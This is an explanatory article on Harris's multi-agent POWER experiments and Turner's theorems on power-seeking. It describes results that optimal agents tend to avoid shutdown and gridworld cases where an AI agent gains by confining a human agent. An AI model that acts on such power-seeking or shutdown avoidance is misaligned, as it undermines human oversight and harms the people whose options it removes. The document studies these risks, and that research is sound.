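# Edouard Harris's multi-agent POWER and the claim of misalignment by default

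## What POWER measures, and why a second agent complicates it

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, ran experiments to test whether AIs that learn faster than humans will compete with humans by default. Simon Suo helped with the code, the concepts and the writing. Harris published the results as a series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers publish and debate. Three of the posts present the research, and the last of these, *Instrumental convergence*, is credited to both men and dated 14 October 2022.

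The words "by default" matter most in that question because Harris wanted to know about agents whose aims are unrelated. Agents with opposite aims will obviously clash. The reason to expect conflict even between agents with unrelated aims is an older thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. If two agents want the same means and there isn't enough for both, they may get in each other's way even though their final goals don't conflict.

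To make this calculable, Harris used the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. The world is a set of states. On a grid with a single agent, the state is the cell where the agent stands. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. When γ is 0.01, practically nothing matters beyond the next step, but when it is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps more than a third of its value.

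Treating a reward function as a goal is a simplification. Alex Turner, whose measure of power Harris borrowed, later called it a misconception in a note at the top of a post by Jacob Stavrianos on the same measure. Turner's objection was that in real training, reward adjusts the system and need not become its goal. This matters less for Harris's grids than for a chatbot, because Harris computed the best policy for each reward function directly, so the reward function, the environment and γ together almost always determine what the agent does.

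### POWER for a single agent

Imagine an agent that will have some goal tomorrow but doesn't yet know which. Where should it stand today? Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned that question into a number. They draw a reward function at random, work out how well the agent could do from a given state, and average over many such draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

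Here V*(s) is the optimal value of state s, the discounted total reward that the best possible policy would collect from there. E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward at the starting state, which is subtracted because the agent did nothing to earn it. What remains is γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. Those weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the fraction at the front turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. POWER is therefore in units of reward, and if rewards range from 0 to 1, POWER does too.

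A state's POWER depends on the distribution of goals used in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its weight on one suitably chosen goal, even a state the agent can never leave can have the highest POWER of any state. Harris used the same distribution throughout, with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

With that distribution and a very short-sighted agent, POWER takes one line of arithmetic. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward counts, so POWER is just the expected value of the best reward within one step. Suppose the agent can reach k cells, counting the one it is on. The chance that all k rewards fall below some number x is x^k, and the average of the largest works out at k/(k + 1). On a 3x3 grid, where the agent can stay put or move up, down, left or right, this gives:

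| Position | Cells within one step | POWER, γ near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.75 |
| Edge | 4 | 0.80 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.83 |

An agent stuck forever in one state has k = 1 and scores 0.50. This is the lowest possible score under this distribution, because an agent with no choice of state still receives the average reward.

Harris then computed POWER on a 7x7 maze. At γ = 0.01, dead ends have the lowest POWER, corridors have more and junctions have the most, and a junction's location makes little difference. The formula predicts these tiers, giving about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 for two, three and four options. Location matters more when the agent is far-sighted. Harris compared two junctions with the same number of immediate exits. From one, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner of the maze, while from the other, near the middle, it can reach any cell within seven.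 As γ rises towards 0.99, the second junction comes to have more POWER than the first, and high POWER becomes concentrated in a small number of central cells. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular 220-cell map in the shape of a robot's face.

If far-sighted agents all value the same few places, they might fight over them. Harris called this only a hint, since the grid had just one agent.

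Harris scaled the colours in the animated heat map to the highest and lowest values in each frame, so a vivid contrast can represent a tiny difference in POWER. Turner and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if an agent can step from either to the other with certainty. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01. The differences vanish as γ approaches 1, because a perfectly patient agent can walk to the best cell from anywhere and stay there (on the 3x3 grid, POWER tends to 0.90 in every cell). "Concentration" here describes which cells have the most POWER, but POWER rises in the outlying cells too. Harris says that absolute POWER always rises with a longer planning horizon, which is true of grids where the agent can stand still but not of every environment. Turner and colleagues give a small counterexample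 in which a state's only neighbour sends the agent straight back, and the state's POWER falls from 0.67 towards 0.58 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

It is also debatable whether POWER deserves its name. A commenter on Harris's first post objected to averaging over goals, because a superhuman machine good only for making paperclips would score badly even though anyone would call it powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would go through two phases. First it would gather resources that a maker of thumbtacks or safety pins would also want, which would raise its POWER. Then it would use up those resources making paperclips, which would close off its other options and lower its POWER. I think the reply is fair up to a point, but it concedes something to the commenter.

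POWER describes a position, not the skill or behaviour of the agent occupying it. The notes to *New Research*, a podcast episode about the work, call it "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI", but calculating that a cell is valuable is different from observing an agent move towards it.

### What Turner's theorems prove

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* address whether agents head for high-POWER states. They rely on a symmetry in the environment. Each policy available to an agent in a given state can be described by how often it would visit every other state, with later visits discounted. Together, these descriptions give a precise account of the agent's options in that state. If swapping some pairs of states makes one state's set of descriptions fit inside another's, then the state with the larger set offers at least the same options. Turner and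 colleagues prove that this state then has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under some further conditions, they prove that actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any starting reward function, it is true for at least half of the distinct reward functions produced by shuffling which states get which rewards.

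Suppose an agent can go left, to permanent shutdown, or right, to a room with two spots where it could settle for good. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the two spots gets it in the other four, where the agent does better by going right. Turner and colleagues generalise this into a theorem about agents that maximise average reward, and conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

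The vote counts every shuffle equally, though, and the people who design AI systems don't choose rewards by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say that their results that hold for every γ require symmetries that are hard to satisfy. The average-reward theorem is easier to apply, but it can't rank the cells of a grid like Harris's, because an agent that can walk anywhere and back has the same long-run destinations from every cell. Harris's maps therefore rest on computation, not on the theorems. The action that leads to more POWER also isn't always the one that most reward functions favor, and in one of Turner and colleagues' examples, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

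All of this concerns one agent with an optimal policy in a finite world that it observes fully. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they add that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. (Later work, including Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), examines how much such arguments imply about real AI systems.)

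### Two agents and the choice of equilibrium

The single-agent formula uses V*, the value an agent gets by acting optimally. With one agent, V* is a definite number because the environment's rules don't change in response to what the agent does. When there is a second agent, the best the first can do depends on what the second does, which may in turn depend on the first.

Game theory's standard answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. One could define V* as an agent's value at equilibrium, but many games have several equilibria, and the agent's value can differ between them. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. If one goes while the other waits, the first gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both wait they get 0 each, and if both go they collide and get −1 each. This game has three equilibria. Robot A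 can go while robot B waits, B can go while A waits, or each can toss a fair coin to decide, which is worth 0 on average to both. A's value is 1 or 0 depending on the equilibrium, and the definition of POWER doesn't specify which one to use.

Stavrianos, working under Turner's mentorship in 2021, avoided the problem by making the players' strategies an input to the measure. The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player receives a private type, which determines what it wants, and everyone knows the distribution that the types come from. All the players then act once, at the same time. Hold their strategies fixed, and call the whole set σ. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best action against the others' strategies, averaged over its own possible types:

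POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

The maximum runs over player i's actions aᵢ, tᵢ is the player's type, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and f is the resulting expected reward. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear, so the formula measures what the player could get, whether or not the player acts to get it.

Stavrianos and Turner's result covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. In such a game total POWER is at least c, and it equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This is because a player's best reply earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy. The players' actual rewards add up to c, so the rewards from their best replies must add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already playing a best reply, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

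Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, so c is 0. Suppose both always show heads. The first player is winning 1 and can't do better, so its POWER is 1. The second is losing 1 but could win 1 by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1. The total is 2, and the surplus over c is what the second player gives up by always showing heads. At the equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can then earn more than 0 on average, so each has POWER 0.

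Stavrianos reads this as a sign of "power-scarcity", meaning that total POWER shrinks as agents get better at taking their opportunities. That fits the intuition that capable agents end up competing, but a higher total doesn't mean the agents are better off overall. In matching pennies, the players' combined winnings are zero in both cases, and the extra POWER comes from chances to exploit the other player's mistakes.

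The theorem doesn't settle Harris's question because it assumes conflict from the start. In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains the other must lose. The proof also fails for agents with independent goals, because their rewards add up to different totals in different outcomes and the total can't be replaced with c. Stavrianos suspected that total POWER would reach its maximum at the opposite extreme, when players have identical rewards, and suggested that some measure of correlation between reward functions might connect the two extremes. Unrelated goals would lie somewhere in between, and no theorem covered that case.

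The other gap is that a Bayesian game of this kind ends after one round of moves. It has no discount factor and no positions to move between, so one can't ask whether a cell that is good for one agent is bad for the other. Stavrianos and Turner planned an extension to games with many steps. Harris instead settled the human's policy first and then optimised the AI's against it, which removes the need to choose an equilibrium.

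## How to compute POWER for a human and an AI

To get around the equilibrium problem, Harris starts by assuming that a powerful AI, running at electronic speeds, would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still. People have a similar advantage over the natural world, which evolution changes so slowly that a person can learn to live in it as if it were fixed. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI with Edouard Harris and hosts the podcast that covered the work, gives the example of trees that took root before the industrial revolution and whose fate now depends entirely on humans.

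The calculation models this assumption by training the two agents in sequence. The human, Agent H, learns first and then stops. The AI, Agent A, learns afterwards, in a world where the human's habits are fixed.

### Choosing the world and the goals

Harris places both agents on a grid and uses joint states, which record both agents' positions. A 3x3 grid where the agents may share a cell has 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Both agents see the current joint state, choose their moves at the same time, and then see the new joint state.

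The next input is a joint distribution of reward functions, from which each draw gives a pair of goals, R_H for Agent H and R_A for Agent A. Harris kept the uniform rewards of the single-agent experiments. But each state now includes both agents' positions, so an agent's goal on the 3x3 grid is a list of 81 random numbers, and Agent H's reward for standing in a given cell depends on where Agent A is. As Harris and Suo point out, when Agent A moves one cell, Agent H faces a different set of rewards. The agents can therefore affect each other even if neither can block the other's movement.

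The main thing to vary is how the two goals relate. Harris measures this with the reward correlation, β, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the agents' rewards:

β = Cov(R_H, R_A) / (σ_H · σ_A)

Here Cov is the covariance and the σ's are the standard deviations. When the goals are independent, one agent's reward function carries no information about the other's, so β is 0. Harris takes this to represent a human who has made no special effort to align the AI. When the goals are identical, R_A equals R_H in every joint state, so β is 1. Harris calls this the perfect alignment regime.

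For values of β between 0 and 1, Harris gives the agents the same reward function with probability β and independent ones otherwise. At β = 0.3, their reward functions are identical in 30% of the draws and independent in the rest. A different way of producing the same β, such as making their goals slightly similar in every draw, could give different results.

Harris describes β as a crude measure of alignment. Two reward functions can be highly correlated overall while the AI's best states are among the human's worst, and an optimising AI will move toward those states.

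### Training the human, then the AI

While Agent H learns, Agent A follows a seed policy, a fixed rule that ignores Agent A's goals. In the published experiments the seed policy is uniformly random, so if Agent A has n possible moves, it makes each with probability 1/n. The seed policy represents the time before anyone has optimised or even built the AI, when its components behave like any other part of nature.

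For each reward function, Agent H then learns the policy that does best under those conditions. In each state s it picks the move a that leads, on average, to the most valuable next state s′:

π_H(s) = argmax over a of E[V_H(s′)]

E is the average over Agent A's random moves. The formula leaves out the reward for being in s because Agent H gets that reward whichever move it makes. If several moves tie, Agent H chooses among them with equal probability.

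Harris found optimal policies by value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the best expected value one step later. Once the values stop changing, the best move in each state is the one with the highest expected value one step later.

The seed policy affects the results. Harris and Suo report, without publishing the data, that in early tests a deterministic seed policy generally left Agent H more vulnerable to Agent A's later optimisation than a random one did. A plausible reason is that Agent H had planned around one exact pattern of movement, which Agent A then abandoned.

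The next step is to freeze Agent H's policies and train Agent A against them. Agent A learns a separate policy for each pairing of a frozen human policy with one of Agent A's reward functions. The formula is the same with the roles reversed, and Agent H's moves now count as part of the environment. Agent A has complete information about what Agent H will do in every state, but Agent H's policies don't account for an AI with goals.

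This arrangement resembles what game theorists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, also have the leader learn more slowly than the follower. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which applies such games to AI alignment, gives the usual intuition that the fast player gets close to its best response while the slow one has barely changed. But Fiez and colleagues' leader knows that the follower will respond and exploits this when choosing a strategy. Agent H commits without knowing that anyone will respond, so Harris's procedure doesn't generally produce a Stackelberg equilibrium. This difference matters a good deal in the worked example below.

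### The two formulas

With both sets of policies in hand, one puts the two agents on the grid together and works out how much reward each can expect from each joint state. The technical appendix to Harris's experiments defines the two POWERs as follows, with the notation lightly simplified here:

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s)]

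V_H(s | π_H, π_A) is the discounted total reward that Agent H collects from joint state s when it follows its frozen policy and Agent A follows its trained one. V_A is the same quantity for Agent A. E is now the average over pairs of reward functions drawn from the joint distribution, where each pair comes with the policies that the agents learned for it. The rest works as in the single-agent formula.

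The appendix is the better source for reproducing the calculation, because equation 1 in the main text appears to contain an error. It subtracts R_A(s) from Agent H's value where the appendix subtracts R_H(s), and Harris and Suo repeat the main-text version in their recap. The appendix must be right, since the reward to remove is Agent H's own. In Harris's experiments the two versions have the same average because both rewards have a mean of 1/2. But at γ = 0.01 the fraction at the front is 99, so if the means differed by 0.1, the error would shift Agent H's POWER by almost 10, on a scale that is supposed to run from 0 to 1. Even with equal means, the main-text version would give a noisier estimate from a finite sample, because Agent H's starting reward would no longer cancel.

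POWER measures something slightly different for each agent. Agent A's policy is the best possible one against the human's frozen policy, so its POWER measures what it could achieve. Agent H's policy was the best possible one before Agent A entered the environment, so its POWER measures how well that policy performs with Agent A present.

Turner and colleagues had already proposed scoring an agent on an imperfect policy. In an appendix, they note that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually come up with for each goal instead of the optimal one. Their agent's policy is imperfect because the agent doesn't know its environment well enough, while Agent H's is imperfect because the environment changed after Agent H had finished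 learning.

### Comparing the two sets of values

Each joint state now has two numbers attached to it, one for each agent. The POWER correlation, α, is the correlation between these numbers across all the joint states:

α = Cov(POWER_H, POWER_A) / (σ(POWER_H) · σ(POWER_A))

β compares what the agents ultimately want, and α compares which situations are useful to them. If α is negative, situations that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. Harris calls it "instrumental misalignment by default" when independent goals are enough to make α negative.

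When the human and the AI have identical goals, α must be 1, and this can be shown without an experiment. They receive the same reward at the same time, whatever either of them does, so their POWERs are equal in every joint state.

Because α sums up a whole environment in one number, it can hide local conflicts. Harris gives the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a game about mining and building. They may benefit from building things together, which could make α positive overall, but if one of them mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

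Gladstone AI has released the code for all of these steps as POWERplay, an open-source Python toolchain that can also regenerate the figures from Harris's posts. The company expects that a graduate student with some Python experience can start reproducing the experiments within an hour.

### A calculation by hand

One can see where a negative α comes from without a computer. The calculation that follows is this reference's own, not Harris's.

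In this example, γ is close to 0, so POWER is the expected reward at the next step. Each agent has either one or two possible moves. When both have two, the next joint state is one of four cells in a two-by-two table, where Agent H chooses the row and Agent A chooses the column. Each agent has its own reward in each cell, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Agent A knows which row Agent H will choose, so it takes the best cell open to it. When the agents' goals are independent, its POWER is 1/2 with one option and 2/3 with two, the same as if it were alone.

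Agent H has a harder problem. If it has only one row, its reward depends on Agent A's choice and averages 1/2. If it has two rows and Agent A has one column, it picks the better of two cells and averages 2/3. But if Agent A also has two columns, Agent H can only pick a row, not a cell. Because it trained against an Agent A that moved at random, it picks the row with the higher average reward.

Suppose Agent H's rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.5 in the bottom row. If Agent A could only choose the left column, Agent H would choose the top row and get 0.9. When Agent A can choose either column, the top row averages 0.50 and the bottom row 0.55, so Agent H chooses the bottom row.

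To find the average loss from this, we can use the fact that the larger of two numbers equals their mean plus half the gap between them. For two single uniform draws, the expected gap is 1/3, so the larger averages the usual 2/3. Two row averages tend to be closer together, because a high reward and a low one in the same row partly cancel. Their expected gap is 7/30, so the larger averages 1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60, or about 0.62.

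The table has the results for independent goals and, in the last column, for identical goals.

| H's options | A's options | H's POWER, independent | A's POWER, independent | Both agents' POWER, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 37/60 | 2/3 | 47/60 |

If each row of the table counts as one state, α is about −0.17 for independent goals, so this small world meets Harris's definition of instrumental misalignment by default. An extra option raises Agent A's POWER from 0.50 to 0.67 and lowers Agent H's from 0.583 to 0.558, where each figure for Agent H is an average over two rows.

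Agent H loses because every option that Agent A gains gives Agent H less control over which cell the two agents end up in. Agent A isn't trying to hurt Agent H, and it gains nothing from Agent H's loss. Its goals are unrelated to Agent H's, so its choice of column is effectively random from Agent H's side. Agent H would lose exactly as much if Agent A had never learned anything and kept moving at random.

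It also matters that Agent H can't predict Agent A's choice. If it knew Agent A's goal and could work out Agent A's reply to each row, as a Stackelberg leader would, it would be choosing between two definite cells. Its POWER would return to 2/3, and α would be exactly 0. Knowing only that Agent A will optimise something wouldn't help. For α to be nonzero, rewards must also depend on joint states. If Agent H cared only about its own position, Agent A's options wouldn't affect it, and α would again be 0.

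With identical goals, Agent H benefits from Agent A's options. When Agent H has one row, a second column raises its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, because Agent A picks the better cell for both of them. When Agent H has two rows, a second column raises its POWER from 2/3 to 47/60. Agent H still chooses the row with the higher average, which is worth 37/60. Agent A then takes the better cell in that row, adding another 10/60.

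Perfect cooperation would do slightly better, since the best of four cells is worth 48/60 on average. The agents fall 1/60 short of that because of Agent H's training. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1 in the top row, Agent H still goes to the bottom row, where Agent A can get at most 0.6. If Agent H had known that its ally was competent, it would have gone to the top row and both would have received 0.9.

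For goals between these extremes, Harris's mixing method makes each POWER a weighted average of its values in the two cases. In this small world, α then rises from −0.17 and reaches 0 when β is about 0.09.

The same reasoning extends to a grid. If Agent H has m options and Agent A has n, Agent H's POWER is the expected value of the largest of m averages, each taken over n uniform draws. As n grows, those averages bunch more closely around 1/2, so Agent H gains less by choosing among them. On a 3x3 grid where the agents can share cells and stay put, Agent H in the centre has a POWER of about 0.69 when Agent A is in a corner and 0.65 when Agent A is also in the centre. Agent H would have a POWER of 0.83 if it were alone on the grid. Across all 81 joint states, α is about −0.6.

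These sums work only when the agents look one step ahead. Over a longer horizon, a trained Agent A heads for the joint states it values and tries to stay near them, while Agent H still acts as if Agent A moved at random. How much this mismatch hurts Agent H depends on the layout of the grid.

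## What the gridworld experiments found

Harris began with the 3x3 grid of 81 joint states, where the agents may share a cell and so can't block each other.

### The 3x3 grid with identical goals

When the agents have the same goal, Agent H has more POWER in the centre than in a corner, as it would alone. It also has more POWER when Agent A is in the centre, as the hand calculation would suggest. Of the 81 joint states, Agent H has the most POWER in the one where both agents are in the central cell.

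Agent A's position matters slightly more to Agent H's POWER than Agent H's own position does. Agent H's POWER is 0.9206 when Agent A is in the centre and Agent H is in a corner, and 0.9139 when Agent H is in the centre and Agent A is in a corner. Harris describes this as the human trusting the AI to look after the human's interests better than the human could. A more literal explanation is that Agent A learned second, so it makes better use of an extra option. The gap is less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, however.

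Harris compares the agents' POWERs with what he calls an alignment plot. Each dot is a joint state, with Agent H's POWER on the horizontal axis and Agent A's on the vertical. An upward slope means that the same states tend to be good for both agents, while a downward slope means that states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. The POWER correlation, α, measures how closely the dots follow a straight line and whether that line rises or falls. When the agents have identical goals, all 81 dots lie on a rising line and α is 1. This result is mathematically necessary, so it mainly serves as a check on the code.

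### The 3x3 grid with independent goals

When the goals are independent, Agent H still has the most POWER in the centre, but now it has more there when Agent A is in a corner than when both agents are in the centre. Its POWER is lower still when Agent H is in a corner. The one-step calculation from the previous section gives the same order, with values of about 0.69, 0.65 and 0.64 (the last assumes that Agent A is also in a corner).

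Agent A's POWER rises as it moves from a corner to an edge to the centre, but it barely changes with Agent H's position. Harris thinks this is because Agent A can exploit Agent H's fixed policy almost perfectly. He says the pattern recurred fairly often, but not always, in experiments he didn't publish. The one-step calculation gives an extreme version of this result, in which Agent A's POWER depends only on how many cells it can choose from.

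Across the 81 joint states, α is about −0.5, so the agents meet Harris's definition of instrumental misalignment by default. In the one-step calculation, α is about −0.6, so the effect doesn't require either agent to plan far ahead.

Agent H has little effect on Agent A's POWER. If Agent A's POWER depended only on its own cell, the dots would fall into three horizontal bands, for corners, edges and the centre. The correlation is negative because the higher bands sit further to the left. Within each band, the dots spread out because Agent H's POWER also depends on its own position, and this spread keeps α well away from −1. In a plot like this, α² can't exceed the share of the variation in Agent H's POWER that is due to Agent A's position, so an α of −0.5 implies that Agent A's position accounts for at least roughly a quarter of that variation.

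The conflict in the 3x3 results is mostly one-sided. Agent H is worse off when Agent A is well placed, but Agent H's position hardly affects Agent A. Harris writes that agents like these "will, in expectation, compete with one another", which suggests a more mutual rivalry than these results show.

### How much agreement brings α up to zero

Harris then used the mixing method described earlier to test how closely the goals must agree before the misalignment disappears. As β increases from 0 to 1, α rises smoothly from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero when β is about 0.2. Harris concludes that overcoming the misalignment takes a "non-trivial amount of alignment effort".

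The 0.2 describes an AI that has exactly the human's goals one time in five and completely unrelated goals the other four times. In those four cases the agents are as misaligned as before, and the fifth case offsets them in the average. The 0.2 doesn't mean that an AI whose goals are always 20% similar to the human's would be safe, or even neutral.

The curve between the two ends also contains less information than it may appear to. As in the hand calculation, each state's POWER at an intermediate β is a straight-line mix of its values at the extremes:

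POWER(β) = β · POWER(1) + (1 − β) · POWER(0)

Harris credits Turner with pointing this out and cautions that the curve's shape depends strongly on the mixing method. In the animated alignment plot, every dot moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

This has a practical use for anyone reproducing the result, because the crossing point can be worked out from the two extreme runs alone. Let P be the POWER that both agents have in a state when their goals are identical, and let H₀ and A₀ be their separate POWERs when their goals are independent. Then α is zero when the covariance of the mixed values is zero:

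β² · Var(P) + β(1 − β) · [Cov(P, H₀) + Cov(P, A₀)] + (1 − β)² · Cov(H₀, A₀) = 0

The last term is negative and represents misalignment by default. The other terms are normally positive, since an agent's own options help it whether or not the other agent shares its goal. The threshold depends on the size of the negative term relative to the others, which varies between environments. In the four-state example worked out by hand in the previous section, the equation gives a β of about 0.09, less than half of Harris's figure of 0.2 for the 3x3 grid. So the 0.2 figure is specific to one small grid and one way of mixing goals, and isn't an estimate of how much alignment an AI needs in general.

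### The maze

The third post in the series returns to the 7x7 maze from the single-agent experiments. The maze has 31 open cells, so two agents who can share a cell have 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and Suo used only independent goals here, and they varied two things: how far ahead the agents look, and whether the agents can block each other. The results for α were:

| | Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) |
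|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| No-overlap rule | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four values are negative, so misalignment by default isn't peculiar to the 3x3 grid.

When the agents are short-sighted and can share cells, the pattern is much the same as before. Agent H has the most POWER when it is at a junction and Agent A is at a dead end. Agent A has the most POWER when it is at a junction, and its POWER depends little on where Agent H is.

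Harris and Suo illustrate this with two joint states in which Agent H is in the same cell. Agent H's POWER is 0.680 when Agent A is next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when Agent A is at a junction elsewhere. If Agent H is at a junction with three exits, it has four options, counting staying put. Agent A has three options in a corridor and four at a junction. With these counts, the one-step calculation gives Agent H about 0.67 and 0.65, close to the reported values. At γ = 0.1, then, Agent H seems to lose POWER for the same reason as in that calculation.

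Far-sighted agents value central positions more than nearby junctions. Agent H has more POWER when it is central and less when Agent A is. But α is only −0.32, compared with −0.54 for the short-sighted agents. This is a little surprising, because the single-agent maps gave some reason to expect far-sighted agents to compete for the same few central cells. One reason for the milder result may be that both agents can occupy the same central cell at once.

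### When the agents can block each other

The no-overlap rule prevents the agents from occupying the same cell, so an agent standing in a corridor blocks the other. It also removes the 31 joint states in which the agents shared a cell, leaving 930.

For short-sighted agents, the rule makes the misalignment milder, raising α from −0.54 to −0.45. The two example states show why. When Agent A is in the corridor next to Agent H, it now blocks one of Agent H's moves, which lowers Agent H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. When Agent A is at the junction, Agent H's POWER hardly changes, from 0.653 to 0.651. Agent H therefore now has slightly less POWER when Agent A is in the corridor than when it is at the junction, whereas before the rule it had more.

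Agent A also has less POWER when the two are side by side, because Agent H is in its way. Both agents have relatively low POWER in these adjacent states, which pulls the dots on the alignment plot towards an upward slope. Harris and Suo say that the agents "collaborate" to avoid one another, but that is too strong a word, since each agent is merely better off with some space around it.

The rule has the opposite effect when the agents are far-sighted, lowering α from −0.32 to −0.45. Harris and Suo trace this to a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. Agent H can't leave the corridor if Agent A stands at the entrance. In the joint states they highlight, Agent A is two steps from being able to close the corridor, and Agent H is in one of two cells where it could be trapped. Agent H's POWER is much lower in those two cells than in the others, and Agent A's POWER is highest when Agent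 H is in them.

Harris and Suo don't spell out why an agent with unrelated goals should benefit from trapping another. A plausible explanation is that Agent A's rewards depend on both agents' positions. For some of its possible goals, Agent A's reward is highest when Agent H is somewhere in that corridor, but Agent H would normally walk away. By blocking the exit, Agent A can keep Agent H close to the position Agent A prefers.

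To trap Agent H, Agent A must stay at the entrance, which gives up its own freedom of movement. A commenter on the first post had asked about this kind of trade-off, using the example of a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000. The buyer has fewer options but may get a better deal. In reply, Harris pointed to the corridor. According to his reading of the POWER maps, Agent A values being able to trap Agent H but would still rather keep its own options open than stand in the entrance. The maps measure the value of the threat, but they don't track Agent A's moves, so they can't be used to work out how often it would carry the threat out.

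The agents' planning horizon matters because Agent A has to walk to the entrance before it can block, and it collects the benefit over many later steps. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, about 35% when γ is 0.9, and almost none when γ is 0.1. Harris and Suo say that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised them. They noticed this while trying different discount factors and didn't publish the data, so 0.9 is a rough figure, and a maze with a longer or shorter corridor might well have a different threshold.

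A few states also seem to account for much of the far-sighted agents' shift in α. On the alignment plot, Agent A's highest POWERs occur at a handful of points in the top left, all states where it could trap Agent H. Outlying points like these can strongly affect a correlation. Recomputing α without them would show how much of the drop from −0.32 to −0.45 is due to the corridor and how much to other effects of the no-overlap rule.

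Even with blocking, the far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) are no more misaligned overall than the short-sighted ones (γ = 0.1), since α is −0.45 for both. But the kind of conflict differs. Short-sighted Agent A reduces Agent H's control somewhat just by having options, whereas far-sighted Agent A gains in some places from Agent H's confinement.

### Reproducing and extending the results

Readers can start checking these numbers with POWERplay, which was announced on 24 October 2022, ten days after the maze results, according to LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page. Its functions for regenerating the posts' figures should also be a good place to look up settings such as the discount factor for the 3x3 grid. The download is about 500 MB because Gladstone AI includes results from finished runs, so new users can see what normal output looks like before they generate their own.

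Users can also design their own environments and policies, for one agent or two, and run the experiments on an ordinary computer. Harris and Suo suggest varying the distribution of rewards, since real rewards are sparser than uniform ones and often follow power laws, with a few very large values and many small ones. They also suggest trying more realistic physical interactions than the no-overlap rule, using other seed policies for Agent A, and looking for other sudden changes like the one in the corridor.

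Harris proposed two further experiments in reply to comments on the first post. One would add a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns and can never leave, to test whether POWER declines over a lifetime as options run out. The other would plot an agent's POWER at each step as it pursues a goal. If Harris's account of the paperclip maker is right, POWER should rise while the agent moves towards junctions and fall as it approaches its target.

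Gladstone AI hoped that a curious graduate student could get new results within a week. No other group appears to have published experiments that name POWERplay, although a thorough citation search might find some.

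## How far the results support misalignment by default

All five two-agent runs that Harris and Suo published with independent goals gave a negative α. Harris calls the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". Whether they are depends on what produces the negative α, and the way Harris assigns rewards matters a great deal.

### What the agents' rewards depend on

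Harris draws a separate random reward for every joint state, so each agent changes the other's "reward landscape" just by moving. Harris and Suo acknowledge this in a footnote. Harris had earlier found it remarkable that misalignment appeared on the 3x3 grid without any direct physical interaction between the agents.

To see how much depends on this, suppose instead that each agent cares only about its own cell and that the two can share cells. (The deductions in the rest of this subsection are this reference's own.) Agent H's rewards and movements then have nothing to do with Agent A, so its POWER is some function f(h) of its own cell h, exactly as if it were alone. Agent A's POWER is likewise a function g(a) of its own cell. Across all the position pairs, every h occurs once with every a, so the average of the products equals the product of the averages:

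Cov(POWER_H, POWER_A) = mean[f(h) · g(a)] − mean[f(h)] · mean[g(a)] = 0

So α is exactly 0, on any map and for any γ at which POWER varies between cells.

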